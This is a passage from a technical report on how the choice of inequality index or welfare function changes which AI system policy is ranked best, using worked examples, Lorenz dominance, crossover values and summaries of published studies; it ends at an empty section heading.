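The first half of the proof generalises the three moves from A to C. It shows that whenever one policy dominates another, some series of gains and equalising transfers leads from the dominated policy to the dominating one.

For the other half, it is enough to find two acceptable rules that disagree whenever the curves cross. Take B and C. If we add up benefits but count no group's benefit above 7.5 units, B scores 37.5 and C scores 36. If we remove the cap, C scores 70 and B scores 50. Both rules use a concave score. (The capped one gives no credit for gains above 7.5, but a tiny credit would satisfy the requirement that every gain counts and would not change the order.)

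| Curves compared | Rules that cannot contradict dominance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Lorenz curves, any means | Indices that obey the principle of transfers and depend only on shares, such as Gini, Theil, Atkinson and the coefficient of variation |
| Generalised Lorenz curves, any means | Welfare functions that treat people alike, obey the principle of transfers and count every gain as good, such as Gini welfare, Kolm's function and Atkinson welfare at every ε above zero |

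The plain average and maximin are limiting cases in the second row. When one policy dominates another, they may rank the two equal, but they never rank the dominated policy higher.

The second row does not cover several rules from earlier sections, including the mean multiplied by one minus the Theil index and any rule that gives extra weight to named customers. It also excludes Chen and Hooker's threshold rule, because that rule can break the principle of transfers. With a threshold of 14.5, moving one unit from C's best-off group to the group with 8 lowers the score by 1, because the rule counts the richer group's loss but not the poorer group's gain. A developer considering any of these rules has to calculate its ranking separately.

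The theorems also take the list of people as given. In the earlier example, an assistant gave two users 6 units of benefit each, and support for a new language added a third user with 3. If the developer lists only users, the old version dominates, because the curves measure benefit per person and the average falls from 6 to 5. If the developer also lists the third person under the old version, with a benefit of zero, the new version dominates. Trannoy and Weymark study rules that treat adding a person at some critical level of benefit as neither good nor bad, so the new user would count as an improvement only if that level were below 3. Listing everyone affected under every option avoids the need to choose a critical level.

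The listed benefits must also be the final ones. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) examined what happens when people trade after receiving their share. They found a case in which greater income inequality leads to unambiguously higher welfare because it changes prices. An AI system could have similar side effects. For example, help with job applications may be worth less to each applicant once every applicant has it.

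### Step 2: Rank the policies under every candidate rule

The developer now needs to rank only B and C, but the full table shows where each rule would put the discarded policies.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Index alone, lowest first* | | | | |
| Gini | D | A | B | C |
| Theil | D | B | A | C |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | D | B | C | A |
| *Welfare, highest first* | | | | |
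| Average | C | A and B tie | | D |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | C | A | B | D |
| Prioritarian, ε = 1 | C | B | A | D |
| Prioritarian, ε = 2 | C | B | D | A |
| Maximin | B | D | C | A |

All three indices select D, so the choice of index does not change the winner here. Multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini selects C instead. Whether the developer minimises an index therefore matters far more than which index they minimise. The next most important factor is whether the developer cares enough about the worst-off to prefer B to C.

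Ordinary Lorenz curves explain why the three indices agree on so much. D's curve is above all the others, and B's is nowhere below C's, so every index in the first row of the earlier table must put D first and B ahead of C. Only A's position relative to B and C can change, and A ranks second, third or fourth depending on which of the three indices is used.

Anyone who chose A before doing any calculations must have had a reason that none of these rules captures. They may have wanted as many groups as possible at the same level while still providing a good average. That aim is coherent, but it gives very little weight to raising the lowest group from 2 units under A to 6 under C.

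### Step 3: Find the crossover

The next step is to calculate welfare under policies B and C over a range of parameter values and find where their ranking changes.

| Family of rules | Parameter | B ranks above C when |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson welfare | ε | ε is above about 6.2 |
| Extended Gini welfare | η | η is above about 3.9 |
| Kolm's exponential function | κ | κ is above about 0.8 |
| Average of the worst-off share | Size of the share | The share is below about 44% |

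Once the crossover is known, a judge only has to decide whether ε should be above 6.2, which is much easier than choosing an exact value. A judge with an ε of 6.2 would take a unit from someone with twice as much as the recipient even if 98.6 per cent of it were lost in the transfer. Few people would go that far, though some might. The median answers in the British survey of life satisfaction implied an ε of between 3 and 7, depending on the starting point, and a quarter of the French respondents had an η above 5.

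Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, suspect that most sociologists would choose a value between −0.5 and 2.5 when judging fairness. They also cite estimates of how fast extra income loses its value, which run from 0 to 10 and cluster around 2. Most of that range favours C.

When two curves cross only once, as those for B and C do, the Atkinson ranking of the two policies switches only once as ε rises. Raising ε always shifts weight towards the bottom, so once the policy with the higher curve at the bottom ranks first, it stays first at every higher ε. Schwartz and Winship state this result for inequality indices, and it holds for welfare too. A developer who thinks ε lies somewhere between 0.5 and 3 therefore needs to check only those two values, because if C ranks first at both, it also ranks first at every value in between.

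With more than one crossing, the order can change and then change back, so the developer has to check values throughout the range. Creedy looked for a simple rule that would predict where rankings by the Atkinson index change and found none. One of his examples has eight people with incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. Each of the following changes reduces the index at low values of ε and increases it at high ones:

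| Change | The index rises when ε is above |
|---|---|
| Cut 5 to 4 and raise 10 to 15 | 1.55 |
| Raise 50 to 60 | 2.25 |
| Raise 20 to 25 | 3.9 |

An analyst who tested only ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 would report that all three changes reduce inequality. At high ε, the index rises for the last two even though they harm nobody, which is another reason to apply this step to welfare instead.

### Step 4: Work out the cost of using the wrong rule

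A developer who is still unsure which side of the crossover is right can compare how much each policy would lose if the other rule turned out to be better. Equally distributed equivalents suit this comparison because they are all in units of benefit.

| If the right rule is | B is worth | C is worth | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 14 | 29% (choosing B) |
| Gini welfare | 8.0 | 9.84 | 19% (choosing B) |
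| ε = 1 | 9.13 | 12.09 | 24% (choosing B) |
| ε = 2 | 8.57 | 10.57 | 19% (choosing B) |
| ε = 10 | 7.69 | 7.12 | 7% (choosing C) |
| ε = 20 | 7.59 | 6.53 | 14% (choosing C) |
| Maximin | 7.5 | 6 | 20% (choosing C) |

C is the safer choice because its largest loss is 20 per cent, under maximin, while B loses nearly that much or more under every moderate rule. Policy D minimises all three indices but is not the best choice under any rule in the table. It loses 7 per cent under maximin and half of the available benefit under the plain average.

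Someone deciding between only the average and maximin could weight each possible loss by their confidence in the rule that implies it. Choosing C loses 1.5 units if maximin is right, and choosing B loses 4 if the average is right, so B has the smaller expected loss only for someone at least 73 per cent confident in maximin. This calculation assumes that a unit lost under one rule is as serious as a unit lost under the other. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty disagree about whether such comparisons make sense, so the 73 per cent figure is a rough guide at best.

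The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 units to every benefit would reduce the largest losses to 9 per cent for C and 17 per cent for B, even though they would still be 1.5 and 4 units. Reporting the losses in both percentages and units is safer.

### Step 5: Allow for sampling error

So far the benefits in the table have counted as exact, but a developer has to estimate them from a sample of users. The *bootstrap* is a general way to find out how much a result could change with a different sample:

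1. Within each group, draw users at random from the original sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the old one.
2. Recalculate the benefits, the winning policy and the crossover.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often each policy wins.

If the same people tried both policies, each draw should keep a person's two results together, because differences between users then largely cancel out.

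Some conclusions about B and C are much more secure than others. Suppose the estimate of each group's benefit has a standard error of 1 unit and the errors are independent. C then leads by more than six standard errors on the plain average and by almost four at ε = 1, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance. Under maximin, however, B's true lead is 1.5 units, and new measurements would put B ahead only about 67 per cent of the time. Quadrupling the number of users would halve the standard errors and raise this to about 95 per cent.

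Maximin does badly here partly because noise lowers B's estimated minimum more than C's. Four of B's groups are tied at 7.5, and the lowest of four noisy estimates averages about 6.5. C has only one group at the bottom, so its lowest estimate averages 5.95, close to the true value of 6. Noise therefore cuts B's average lead by about two-thirds, from 1.5 to 0.55. The bootstrap does not correct this bias, because resampling adds more noise to already noisy estimates. One remedy is to use half of the data to identify the worst-off group and the other half to measure its benefit.

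The crossover is even more sensitive to the estimates for the lowest group. If C's lowest group gets 7 units instead of the estimated 6, the crossover rises from 6.2 to about 20. If that group gets 5, the crossover falls to about 3.5, which is within the range the British answers implied. A crossover reported without an interval can therefore look far more precise than it is.

For a single value of ε, Creedy's formulas for the large-sample standard errors of the Atkinson index and the equally distributed equivalent are quicker to use than the bootstrap. If a random sample of 500 users divided evenly among C's five levels of benefit, the standard error of C's equivalent at ε = 2 would be 0.23. The formulas do not work for maximin, because the minimum depends on one group and that group can change from sample to sample.

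Sampling error can also undermine the first step. C dominates A, but their curves touch at two points, so a tiny change could make them cross. For example, a rule that ignores any benefit a group receives above 12 units gives A and C the same average, 10, and gives B 8.4. If C's second-lowest group had 7.9 units instead of 8, this rule would rank A first. A developer should therefore keep a policy in the comparison unless the margin against it clearly exceeds the sampling error. *Better Off or More Apart?* (Beach, 2022) provides formal tests for this, which compare the shares or average incomes of successive slices of the population and account for the sampling error in every slice.

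### How often real distributions disagree

Lorenz curves also cross in real income data, which matters because a reader could reasonably suspect that A, B, C and D were built to disagree. Schwartz and Winship checked how often curves cross using figures that the economist Simon Kuznets published in 1963 on the distribution of income in 12 countries around 1950. The curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs of countries, so dominance could settle which country was more equal in only 16.

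Schwartz and Winship also ranked the countries by four common measures. An earlier version of their paper reports rank correlations between the measures from 0.29 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. For each pair of measures, the next table also gives the number of country pairs that the two measures rank in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in opposite orders, out of 66 |
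|---|---|---|
| Gini and mean relative deviation | 0.97 | 3 |
| Gini and coefficient of variation | 0.87 | 10 |
| Coefficient of variation and mean relative deviation | 0.87 | 9 |
| Gini and standard deviation of logarithms | 0.61 | 18 |
| Mean relative deviation and standard deviation of logarithms | 0.57 | 19 |
| Coefficient of variation and standard deviation of logarithms | 0.29 | 28 |

India was the eleventh most equal country by the Gini index and the third by the standard deviation of logarithms. Sweden was fourth by the first measure and eleventh by the second.

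These figures overstate how much sound measures disagree, because two of the four violate the principle of transfers. The mean relative deviation is a version of the average distance from the mean, which Dalton rejected because it violates the principle. The standard deviation of logarithms can even rise when a richer person gives money to a poorer one. If nine people have $1 each and a tenth person has $1 million, giving half of the million to one of the nine raises the measure from 1.80 to 2.28. The Gini index and the coefficient of variation both satisfy the principle, and they disagreed on 10 pairs, or 15 per cent.

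But sound measures can disagree more than that. The paper lists the Atkinson index for each country at several values of ε, and at least 20 of the 66 pairs of countries change order between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, both well within the range that people defend. India and the United States swap places at about ε = 1.75, because India's poorest fifth and richest twentieth both had larger shares of income than their American counterparts (7.8 per cent against 4.8 for the poorest fifth, and 33.5 per cent against 20.4 for the richest twentieth).

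The data are old, cover only 12 countries and divide each population into seven groups, which could hide some crossings. They also concern ordinary Lorenz curves, and the rate of crossing can be quite different for generalised curves. Among policies A to D, for example, two of the six pairs of ordinary curves cross, compared with four of the six pairs of generalised curves. The Kuznets figures are good evidence that crossings are not rare, but 50 in 66 is not a reliable forecast for AI policies.

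When indices disagree about two versions of a system, a developer can use the disagreement to look for the part of the distribution where the versions differ. Kuznets compared richer and poorer countries this way. He found that richer countries had lower Gini indices but about the same standard deviation of log income, which responds more to incomes at the bottom. He concluded that economic development was associated with less inequality at the top of the distribution and made little difference at the bottom.

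### What can still be said when curves cross once

Most Lorenz curves that cross do so only once. In the Kuznets data, 46 of the 50 crossing pairs crossed exactly once, and *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves* describes multiple crossings as very rare in empirical work. A single crossing gives the Atkinson family one crossover, as it did for B and C, and one further assumption can sometimes make a much wider set of rules agree.

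Schwartz and Winship call this assumption the *principle of diminishing transfers*. It holds that moving $5,000 from someone with $25,000 to someone with nothing reduces inequality more than moving $5,000 from someone with $125,000 to someone with $100,000, even though the gap is $25,000 in both cases. The Atkinson and Kolm functions satisfy the principle, but the Gini index and the coefficient of variation do not. Schwartz and Winship consider it debatable whether the principle suits anything other than income, so a developer measuring hours saved or correct answers would have to argue for it.

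In *More on the measurement of inequality* (written in 1973, published in 2008), Atkinson used third-order stochastic dominance to examine when distributions can be ranked even though their Lorenz curves cross. If two distributions have the same mean and their curves cross once, this condition reduces to comparing variances. If the distribution whose curve is higher at the bottom also has a variance no larger than the other's, it is better under every sum of increasing, concave scores that satisfies diminishing transfers.

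For example, suppose one policy gives four users (4, 16, 20, 40) and another gives them (8, 12, 19, 41). The running totals are 4, 20, 40, 80 and 8, 20, 39, 80, so the curves cross once and ordinary dominance cannot rank the policies. The second policy's curve is higher at the bottom, and its variance is lower (162.5 against 168). Every rule of this kind therefore prefers the second policy, and the developer does not need to choose between these rules.

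The variance check fails for A and B, which would be the main candidates if the developer had to withdraw C. The worst-off do better under B, but its variance is 25 and A's is 16, so some rules that satisfy diminishing transfers must rank A above B. Kolm's function does this when κ is below about 0.10, but Atkinson welfare ranks B above A at every ε above zero. A developer who tested only the Atkinson family would therefore wrongly conclude that the choice of B over A did not depend on the rule.

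## What happened when researchers changed the index or welfare function of an AI system

Policies A to D are invented, so they cannot show how often changing the rule changes what a real system does. A few researchers have tested this by changing the welfare function of an AI system, or of a rule learned from data, and checking whether the decision changed. The decision changed a great deal in some cases and not at all in others.

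### A short list of policies for every ε

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, asked how many policies people need to consider if they cannot agree on ε. They used the p-mean, where p = 1 − ε, and looked for a *portfolio*, a short list of policies in which, for every p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy achieves at least a fraction α of the highest p-mean available. If α is 0.9, people who disagree about ε will each find a policy on the list that is within 10 per cent of the best by their own standard.

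The algorithm builds the list from the maximin end:

1. Choose α.
2. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of groups, and find the best policy there. At this value the p-mean is at most 1/α times the minimum, so the policy is also good enough for maximin and for every p in between.
3. Raise p for as long as that policy is sure to achieve at least α times the best available p-mean.
4. Find the best policy at the new p, add it to the list and return to step 3. Stop when p reaches 1, which is the plain average.

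Step 3 does not require checking every value of p, because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. If the policy's p-mean at the lower end of an interval is at least α times the best available at the upper end, the policy is good enough for every p in between. The algorithm finds such intervals by repeatedly halving the range.

For policies A to D with α = 0.9, the search would start at p = −15.3, or ε = 16.3, where B is best. B stays within 10 per cent of the best policy until ε falls to about 3.6. C is best there and at every lower ε, so the portfolio is B and C, the same two policies that remained after the dominated ones were removed. A portfolio of one policy would be C, with α = 0.8, because C falls short of the best policy by at most 20 per cent, which happens under maximin.

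Kim and colleagues prove that, regardless of the number of groups, the length of the list grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. Each new policy, except possibly the last, joins the list only after the best available p-mean has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α, and it cannot rise by more than a factor of κ in total. With κ = 10 and α = 0.9, the proof limits the list to 44 policies, but the lists in their experiments never had more than ten.

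They tried the method on three problems:

- **Disaster aid.** A simulated agency divides supplies among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, which differ in income, population density and distance from critical infrastructure.
- **Health calls.** ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends mothers health information in automated voice messages and has enough health workers to phone only some of them. Each reward function gives priority to different social groups.
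- **Taxis.** A simulated taxi that can carry one passenger at a time chooses among four routes.

The table gives the fraction of the best available p-mean that each portfolio achieved at whichever p it served worst.

| Problem | One policy | Two | Three | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 0.706 | 0.904 | 0.937 | 1.000 (five policies) |
| Health calls | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 1.000 (seven policies) |
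| Taxis | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 (ten policies) |

The taxi results are uneven, and the score dropped to 0.87 for a portfolio of eight policies. Adding a policy to a portfolio can't lower its score, but the researchers computed each portfolio separately, so a larger one may not include the policies in a smaller one. They attribute the drop mainly to randomness in training.

A method in the same paper that needs less computation found a single policy for disaster aid that reached 0.885, so the figure of 0.706 does not mean that any such policy must lose 29 per cent for somebody. The choice of p still mattered for disaster aid, because the best single policy that either method found was 11.5 per cent short at some p. It mattered about half as much for health calls, where the method that needs less computation found a single policy that reached 0.938.

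Trying a few arbitrary values of p worked less well than using the algorithm. For disaster aid, the best policies at five random values reached 0.889 on average, while the algorithm's five reached 1.000. An analyst who checks only a few familiar values of ε could miss a policy in the same way.

These figures measure lost welfare, and even when the loss is small, who benefits can differ greatly. At ε = 6.2, B and C are equally good, but the worst-off group has 7.5 units under one and 6 under the other, while the best-off group has 20 under one and 28 under the other. In the health programme, a portfolio of three policies affected age and education groups quite differently. The researchers also chose from finite sets of policies they had already trained, and a portfolio built for p-means gives no guarantee about Gini welfare.

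### Preschool places under four objectives

While Kim and colleagues varied one parameter, Terschuur (2025) compared four objectives in *Locally Robust Policy Learning*, using survey data on 2,971 Americans. Terschuur estimated how preschool affected their average earnings between the ages of 25 and 35, then trained a small decision tree to decide which children should attend, based only on the parents' income and the mother's years of education. Nobody has deployed the tree, but developers can use the same kind of method to decide who gets a service.

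The objectives were:

- **Average:** mean earnings.
- **Inequality:** mean earnings multiplied by one minus the Gini index.
- **Opportunity:** the same formula, but with the Gini index of the earnings that people's circumstances predict. These include sex, race and parental income, so inequality that they do not predict carries no penalty.
- **Mobility:** a link between parents' income and children's earnings as close to zero as possible. The measure, Kendall's τ, takes random pairs of people and subtracts the share in which the one with richer parents earns less from the share in which that person earns more.

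| Rule | Attending preschool | Mean earnings | Gini | Opportunity Gini | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for average and for opportunity | 84% | $39,727 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Best for inequality | 87% | $39,383 | 0.386 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Best for mobility | 50% | $35,951 | 0.383 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Everyone attends | 100% | $38,778 | 0.383 | 0.142 | 0.150 |
| Nobody attends | 0% | $34,169 | 0.400 | 0.162 | 0.148 |

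Replacing the average with Gini welfare changed one number in the tree, an income threshold that fell from $51,515 to $37,699. A child whose parents earn $40,000 and whose mother has 16 years of education gets a preschool place under the Gini rule. The average rule denies the place because preschool appears to lower the average earnings of such children. Gini welfare never rises when a change only makes people worse off, so giving these children places can raise it only if preschool also raises some of the lower earnings in the group.

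Switching from the average rule to the Gini rule made very little difference. Mean earnings fell by $344, or less than 1 per cent. The average rule's Gini welfare, calculated as the published mean times one minus the published Gini, is about $24,150, and Terschuur reports $24,165 for the Gini rule. Rounding in the published Gini could account for that difference, so the two rules are practically tied even on Gini welfare.

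The mobility objective cut mean earnings by 9.5 per cent. It contains no term for the average, so optimising it can deny preschool places to children who would gain from them and give those places to children who would lose. But it lowered τ from 0.150 to 0.086, far more than any other rule did. A developer who adopted this objective without giving some weight to total benefit would repeat the mistake of minimising an index.

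Sending everyone to preschool gives a lower Gini index than the Gini rule does (0.383 compared with 0.386), but it lowers mean earnings by another $605. The Gini rule has the highest opportunity Gini of the three learned rules, so it reduced total inequality while slightly increasing the part that family background and other circumstances predict.

The estimates rely on observational data in which families chose whether to send their children to preschool. The analysis assumes that the recorded background variables account for the relevant differences between the two groups. It also leaves out the cost of preschool and differences in its quality. Terschuur doubts that allocating places by family background would be enforceable or ethical.

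### How many questions should an assistant ask?

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies whether a chatbot should answer a vague request at once or first ask what the user wants. In the model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences about the answer, such as whether an email should be formal. The chatbot asks about k of them and guesses the rest. The user's benefit is n, minus the burden of answering the questions, minus the number of wrong guesses.

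Suppose n is 6, asking a question lowers a user's utility as much as a wrong guess does, and two types of user have exactly opposite preferences. The common type makes up 90 per cent of users. An assistant that asks nothing and always guesses the common type's preferences gives those users a utility of 6 and everyone else 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, it learns the user's type and everyone gets 5. An assistant that maximises the average therefore asks nothing, and the minority never gets a useful answer. Under an Atkinson welfare function, asking is better when ε is above about 0.42.

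The researchers also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and set the cost of a question at 0.3 of a wrong guess. As ε rose, so did the best number of questions:

| ε | Best number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 |

The last row has a problem. Everyone likes exactly two of the ten, so an assistant that asks nothing and guesses "not liked" ten times makes exactly two mistakes about each person. Everyone then has a benefit of 8, compared with 7 if the assistant asks all ten questions. Every welfare function in this report that increases with people's benefits is therefore higher when the assistant asks nothing. Park and colleagues instead had the system fill in the answers it predicted were most likely, so their result shows that the best number of questions can depend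 on ε for a given way of guessing, not that the assistant should ask about everything.

Greater aversion to inequality can also mean that the assistant should ask fewer questions. In the theoretical model, where a question reduces a user's benefit as much as a wrong guess does, the best number of questions can rise with ε at first and then fall back to zero. If the assistant asks about everything, the questions use up every user's whole benefit. When it guesses some preferences instead, the only users who get nothing are those for whom every guess is wrong. At very high ε, the goal is to make users who get nothing as rare as possible.

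For each possible set of answers, exactly one combination of preferences makes all the remaining guesses wrong. One more yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible sets of answers, and so the number of combinations that leave a user with no benefit. The assistant does best by asking nothing and mixing the two types' preferences in its guesses. This reversal did not appear in the sushi test because each question there reduced users' benefit so little that everyone still had some after ten questions.

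In the model, all users find questions equally burdensome, and the assistant has information about how preferences vary across the population. Before using the model to set the number of questions, a developer would have to measure how burdensome users find them and how preferences vary. The developer also can't assume that the effect of ε will have the same size or direction in another product.

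### Cases where the decision stayed the same

Terschuur's opportunity objective selected the same rule as maximising average earnings. Preschool appeared to help most children but to reduce the earnings of those with highly educated mothers. The rule therefore gave places to most children but not to that group, which also weakened the link between background and earnings. Circumstances predicted 44 per cent of earnings inequality in the original sample and 35 per cent under the rule. Terschuur warns that the two objectives may select different rules in other data.

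*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger case of agreement. It tests how language models advise parties whose results depend on each other's choices, using 1,535 scenarios, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In each scenario, both parties face the same kind of choice between two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. The researchers scored these outcomes with three welfare functions: the sum of the two payoffs, the lower payoff, and a version of Nash welfare that multiplies the two parties' gains, each measured from that party's worst payoff.

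All three functions selected the same best outcomes in 90 per cent of the scenarios. They disagreed only in scenarios based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each would prefer the other to swerve. The structure of the games explains this pattern.

| Structure of the best outcomes | Games | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is best for both parties | Stag Hunt, No Conflict | 345 |
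| Two outcomes are equally good, or each party prefers a different one | Coordination, Battle of the Sexes | 321 |
| Cooperation has the largest total and protects the worse-off party | Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 |
| Cooperation protects the worse-off party, but another outcome may have as large a total | Chicken | 379 |

Suppose both drivers get 3 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The totals for (3, 3) and (5, 1) are equal, but (3, 3) has the higher minimum payoff. It also has higher Nash welfare, because the gains over −10 multiply to 13 × 13 = 169 for (3, 3) and 15 × 11 = 165 for (5, 1). If the 5 becomes a 6, the unequal outcome has the higher sum, 7 to 6, and the higher Nash welfare, 176 to 169, so (3, 3) ranks higher only on the minimum payoff. Nash welfare agrees with the sum here because measuring gains from a disaster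 makes it behave much like a plain sum.

Most of the disagreement in the benchmark was over ties. The outcome where both parties swerved had the largest total in 61 per cent of the Chicken scenarios and tied for it in another 33 per cent. The unequal outcome had a larger total in only 6.1 per cent, or about 23 scenarios in the whole benchmark. Those were the only scenarios where a developer had to choose between the largest total and the better result for the worse-off party.

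Cobben and colleagues reported only the sum of payoffs in their main results because the three welfare functions agreed so often. On average, the 15 models they tested chose the action with the highest total payoff 61 per cent of the time. In games other than Chicken, scoring by the lower payoff or by Nash welfare would have counted the same choices as correct, so the models' failures in those games do not depend on which function one prefers.

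GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and supplied the payoffs, so the researchers checked whether the results depended on its numbers. They redrew the payoffs 1,000 times for each scenario, keeping each party's ranking of the outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also kept cooperation's higher total payoff. The outcome with the largest total changed in 67 per cent of the draws for Chicken and never in the other games.

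The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to these games and is not an estimate for AI decisions in general. Two parties in matching positions often have an option that is both equal and good, but a developer choosing between groups of users with different needs may have none.

### What has to be true of the options

The welfare functions that the dominance test covers must agree whenever one option dominates the others, as cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This tends to happen when the people with least also gain most from what the system hands out. For example, if two pupils are at 4 and 10 and there is one tutoring place, the functions all favour giving it to the pupil at 4 when that pupil would also gain more from it.

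| Gain to weaker pupil | Gain to stronger pupil | Place goes to weaker | Place goes to stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | (10, 10) | (4, 13) |
| 3 | 6 | (7, 10) | (4, 16) |

In the first row, helping the weaker pupil gives the larger total and the higher minimum, so the average, Gini welfare, Atkinson welfare and maximin all favour it. In the second row, the average favours helping the stronger pupil, while maximin, Gini welfare and Atkinson welfare with ε = 1 favour helping the weaker one. A developer can often tell which row applies by checking whether the users who get the least from a system would also gain the most from more of it.

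The decision can also stay the same because there are few options. Suppose a specialist has 12 hours to divide between two users. The first user gains 2 units of benefit per hour received, and the second gains 1. An Atkinson judge with ε = 1 gives each user 6 hours, for benefits of (12, 6). A judge with ε = 2 gives the first user about 5 hours and the second about 7, for benefits of about (9.9, 7.0). But if the only choices are to divide the hours equally or give all 12 to one user, both judges choose the equal division.

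As ε varies, a system with finely graded options therefore tends to change its decision in many small steps, while a system with few options changes it in a few large ones. Terschuur's trees could split parental income only at every tenth percentile, which may have hidden a small difference between the average and opportunity rules, and Kim and colleagues' finite sets of policies could have hidden differences too. When a study reports that the decision did not change, the reason may be that the system had few alternatives.

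### Seven measures of one feed

Researchers have also used inequality indices to describe systems already running. LinkedIn used the Atkinson index to compare versions of its product. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) compares seven measures on Twitter's algorithmic feed. The data cover more than 100 million authors who posted in August 2021 and had at least one follower. The researchers counted how often readers viewed, liked, shared or replied to each author's posts, and how often they clicked on the author's profile. A view counted if at least half of the post was on screen for at least half a second.

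Attention was most concentrated for actions that shared a post with the reader's own followers. The researchers also used the measures to look for algorithms that made exposure more unequal, and found that suggestions of posts from outside a reader's network were more skewed for users with fewer followers.

Which measure an analyst picks can matter here as well. Applied to policies A and B, the seven measures split four to three. (The calculations treat everyone within a group as having the same benefit.)

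| Measure | A | B | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.16 | 0.20 | A |
| Share of the top 20% | 24% | 40% | A |
| Size of the bottom group that holds half the total | 58% | 67% | A |
| Size of the bottom group that holds as much as the top 20% | 37% | 53% | A |
| Atkinson index, ε = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | B |
| 90th percentile divided by 10th | 6 | 2.67 | B |
| Top 20%'s share divided by bottom 20%'s | 6 | 2.67 | B |

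The share of the top 20 per cent depends only on how well that group does, so it doesn't reflect the gap between A's lowest group and everyone else. The two ratios depend directly on that gap. An analyst has a reason to report the top share if the worry is that a few authors take most of the attention, but needs a measure of the bottom if the worry is about authors whom nobody sees.

Data with many zeros limit the choice further. Authors whose posts got no likes count as zero, so the Atkinson index for likes is 1 at any ε of 1 or more. An analyst of a feed like Twitter's therefore needs an ε below 1 or a different measure. The index approaches 1 as ε grows only when someone has nothing, though Lazovich and colleagues state this without the condition. For policy B, the limit is 1 − 7.5/10 = 0.25.

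Lazovich and colleagues chose these measures partly because they do not require demographic data, which companies often lack or avoid collecting. But the measures ignore who gets the least, so none of the seven would change if two authors swapped all their likes. A feed that gave little attention to one ethnic group could therefore get the same scores as a feed that distributed the same amounts at random, and detecting the difference would require data on group membership.

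### Two earlier attempts to learn the rule

The AI Economist is one of two well-known systems that used AI to design redistribution. Zheng and colleagues trained its tax planner to maximise equality times productivity, and separately a sum of utilities that gives more weight to lower-income agents. An early version of the paper, from 2020, reported that the planner improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over standard alternatives. That figure depends on whether the score uses the adjusted or the ordinary Gini index, because extra income for the richest agent affects the score differently under each.

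In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI to design a redistribution rule that most players of an online investment game would vote for, so the researchers did not have to choose an inequality index. Players started with unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund, and the rule then divided the returns. The AI's rule reduced the initial inequality, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority of votes against rules designed by people.

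The distributive value in that system came from the players' votes, but counting votes is also a way to weigh people's interests. If a change gives three players 1 unit each and takes 10 from a fourth, it wins by three votes to one. If the players had started with equal amounts, the change would be worse by the average, Gini welfare and maximin.

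## Reporting how far a decision depends on the index

Suppose a developer announces that a new policy has a mean benefit of 10 and a Gini index of 0.20. Policy B fits that description, but so does a policy that gives one group nothing and the other four 12.5 each. A prioritarian with ε = 1 would value B at 9.13 and the other policy at zero. Readers of the announcement cannot tell which of the two the developer chose, so they cannot tell whether they would have chosen it too.

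### What to publish

A report needs ten items if readers are to check the decision against their own values.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The benefit measured, and what counts as zero | At ε = 7, B beats C on the original scale but loses to it if everyone has 10 units more |
| The people counted, the groups and their sizes | A system can look equal among its users because the figures leave out everyone else |
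| The index or welfare function, with its parameter | An Atkinson index of 0.25 describes different distributions at different values of ε |
| Who chose the rule, and when | A developer who chose it after seeing the results may have picked the rule that favoured a preferred policy |
| Every option compared | If C is missing from the list, B looks best at ε = 2 |
| Which options dominate others | Readers can discard a dominated policy without settling on a rule |
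| Crossover values | Readers only have to decide which side of the crossover they are on |
| The loss if a rival rule is right | Using the wrong rule may cost 1 per cent of the benefit or 30 |
| Sampling error | Under maximin, new measurements would put C ahead of B about a third of the time |
| The outcome vectors | Readers can apply a rule that the developer left out |

The outcome vectors matter most, because a reader who has them can recalculate the dominance results, crossovers and losses. A developer with millions of users can publish the average benefit in each twentieth of the population, from the worst-off upward. Averages are more useful than percentile cut-offs because they add up to the running totals in the dominance test. The developer should also report how many people get nothing, since a single zero can decide the result when ε is 1 or more. The report should name the worst-off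 groups, because the indices stay the same if two groups swap places.

Readers also need help interpreting the numbers. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, observe that researchers often select equity criteria "in an ad hoc manner" and that it is unclear how to interpret the Atkinson family's parameter, ε, in practice. A report should therefore explain what its value of ε implies for a trade-off between two people. It also helps to give the range of the index. With five groups, for example, the Gini index has a maximum of 0.8, so a value of 0.4 is halfway to the maximum. Rampisela points out that the possible range of some fairness measures for recommender systems is unclear.

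### A completed report for policies A to D

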